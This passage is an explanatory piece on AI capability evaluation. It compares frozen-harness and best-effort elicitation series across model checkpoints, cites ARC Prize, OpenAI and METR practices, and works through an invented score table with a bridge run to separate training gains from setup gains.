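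Progress looks slower as scores approach 100%, even if the model is improving steadily. Suppose each stretch of training raises the log-odds of success by 1. A checkpoint at 50% rises to 73%, but one at 95% rises only to 98%. Someone looking at the percentages could wrongly conclude that training has stopped helping. The team then needs harder tasks, which means starting a new series. In the meantime, cost or the number of steps can still separate checkpoints. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's scores at no effort and maximum effort were only 1.9 points apart, but the runs cost $23,457 and $17,332 respectively.

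### The case for keeping two series

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer result. ARC Prize wants to compare models through one minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings they use in its products. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes scores from both harnesses.

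A team testing checkpoints has the same choice. In the notation used earlier, a frozen series compares $S(c_2,u_0)$ with $S(c_1,u_0)$, where $u_0$ is the setup the team chose at the start. A best-effort series instead reports

$$B(c) = \max_{u \in U_c} S(c,u),$$

where $U_c$ is the set of setups the team tried with checkpoint $c$. This is elicitation, the attempt to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible. A rise in $B$ can come from training or from finding a better setup.

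One argument for a frozen setup is that best-effort scores are hard to compare, because a team may spend two days on one checkpoint's prompts and two weeks on the next one's. The highest score among many setups is also partly luck, just as the highest score among many checkpoints is. The team should therefore run the winning setup again and record how many setups it tried and how long it spent.

For a safety decision, the frozen score can be dangerously low. If a checkpoint solves 40% of hacking tasks in an old harness and 80% in a better one, an attacker would use the better one. Even $B(c)$ is only evidence that the model can do at least this much, because the team may have missed a better setup. METR follows a modest version of best effort. It has used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and its preliminary results suggest that each model does better in the harness METR chose for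 it.

A safety judgment also needs more than one number. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. It judged the model low-risk partly because the estimate fit the existing trend. METR couldn't measure Sol's horizon reliably, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models in software and research and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

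Keeping two series makes it possible to answer both questions. The team runs the frozen setup at every checkpoint and makes a best-effort attempt at a few, especially before a decision about safeguards. In this invented example, it has done both at three checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen setup | 30 | 36 | 38 |
| Best effort | 34 | 48 | 63 |

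Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the frozen score rises by 2 points and the best-effort score by 15. The team can find out why with a bridge run, which tests checkpoint 2 in the setup where checkpoint 3 scored 63. If checkpoint 2 scores 50 there, the new weights account for 13 of the 15 points and the better setup for 2. In that case, the frozen harness is out of date and fails to measure most of the improvement from training.

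If checkpoint 2 scores 61 instead, the new weights account for only 2 points, and the frozen line correctly showed the effect of training. But the team's earlier score of 48 underestimated checkpoint 2 by 13 points. If the team chose safeguards based on that score, it should check whether they were strong enough.

The frozen series can support a claim such as "training between checkpoints 2 and 3 added 2 points in this setup", provided the difference is larger than the noise, but it can't show how capable checkpoint 3 is in a better harness. The best-effort series can support the claim that checkpoint 3 can score about 63, once a repeat run confirms it. It can't show that training caused the rise from 48, or that 63 is the highest score anyone could get. When a safety threshold lies between the two scores, the team should act on the higher one.
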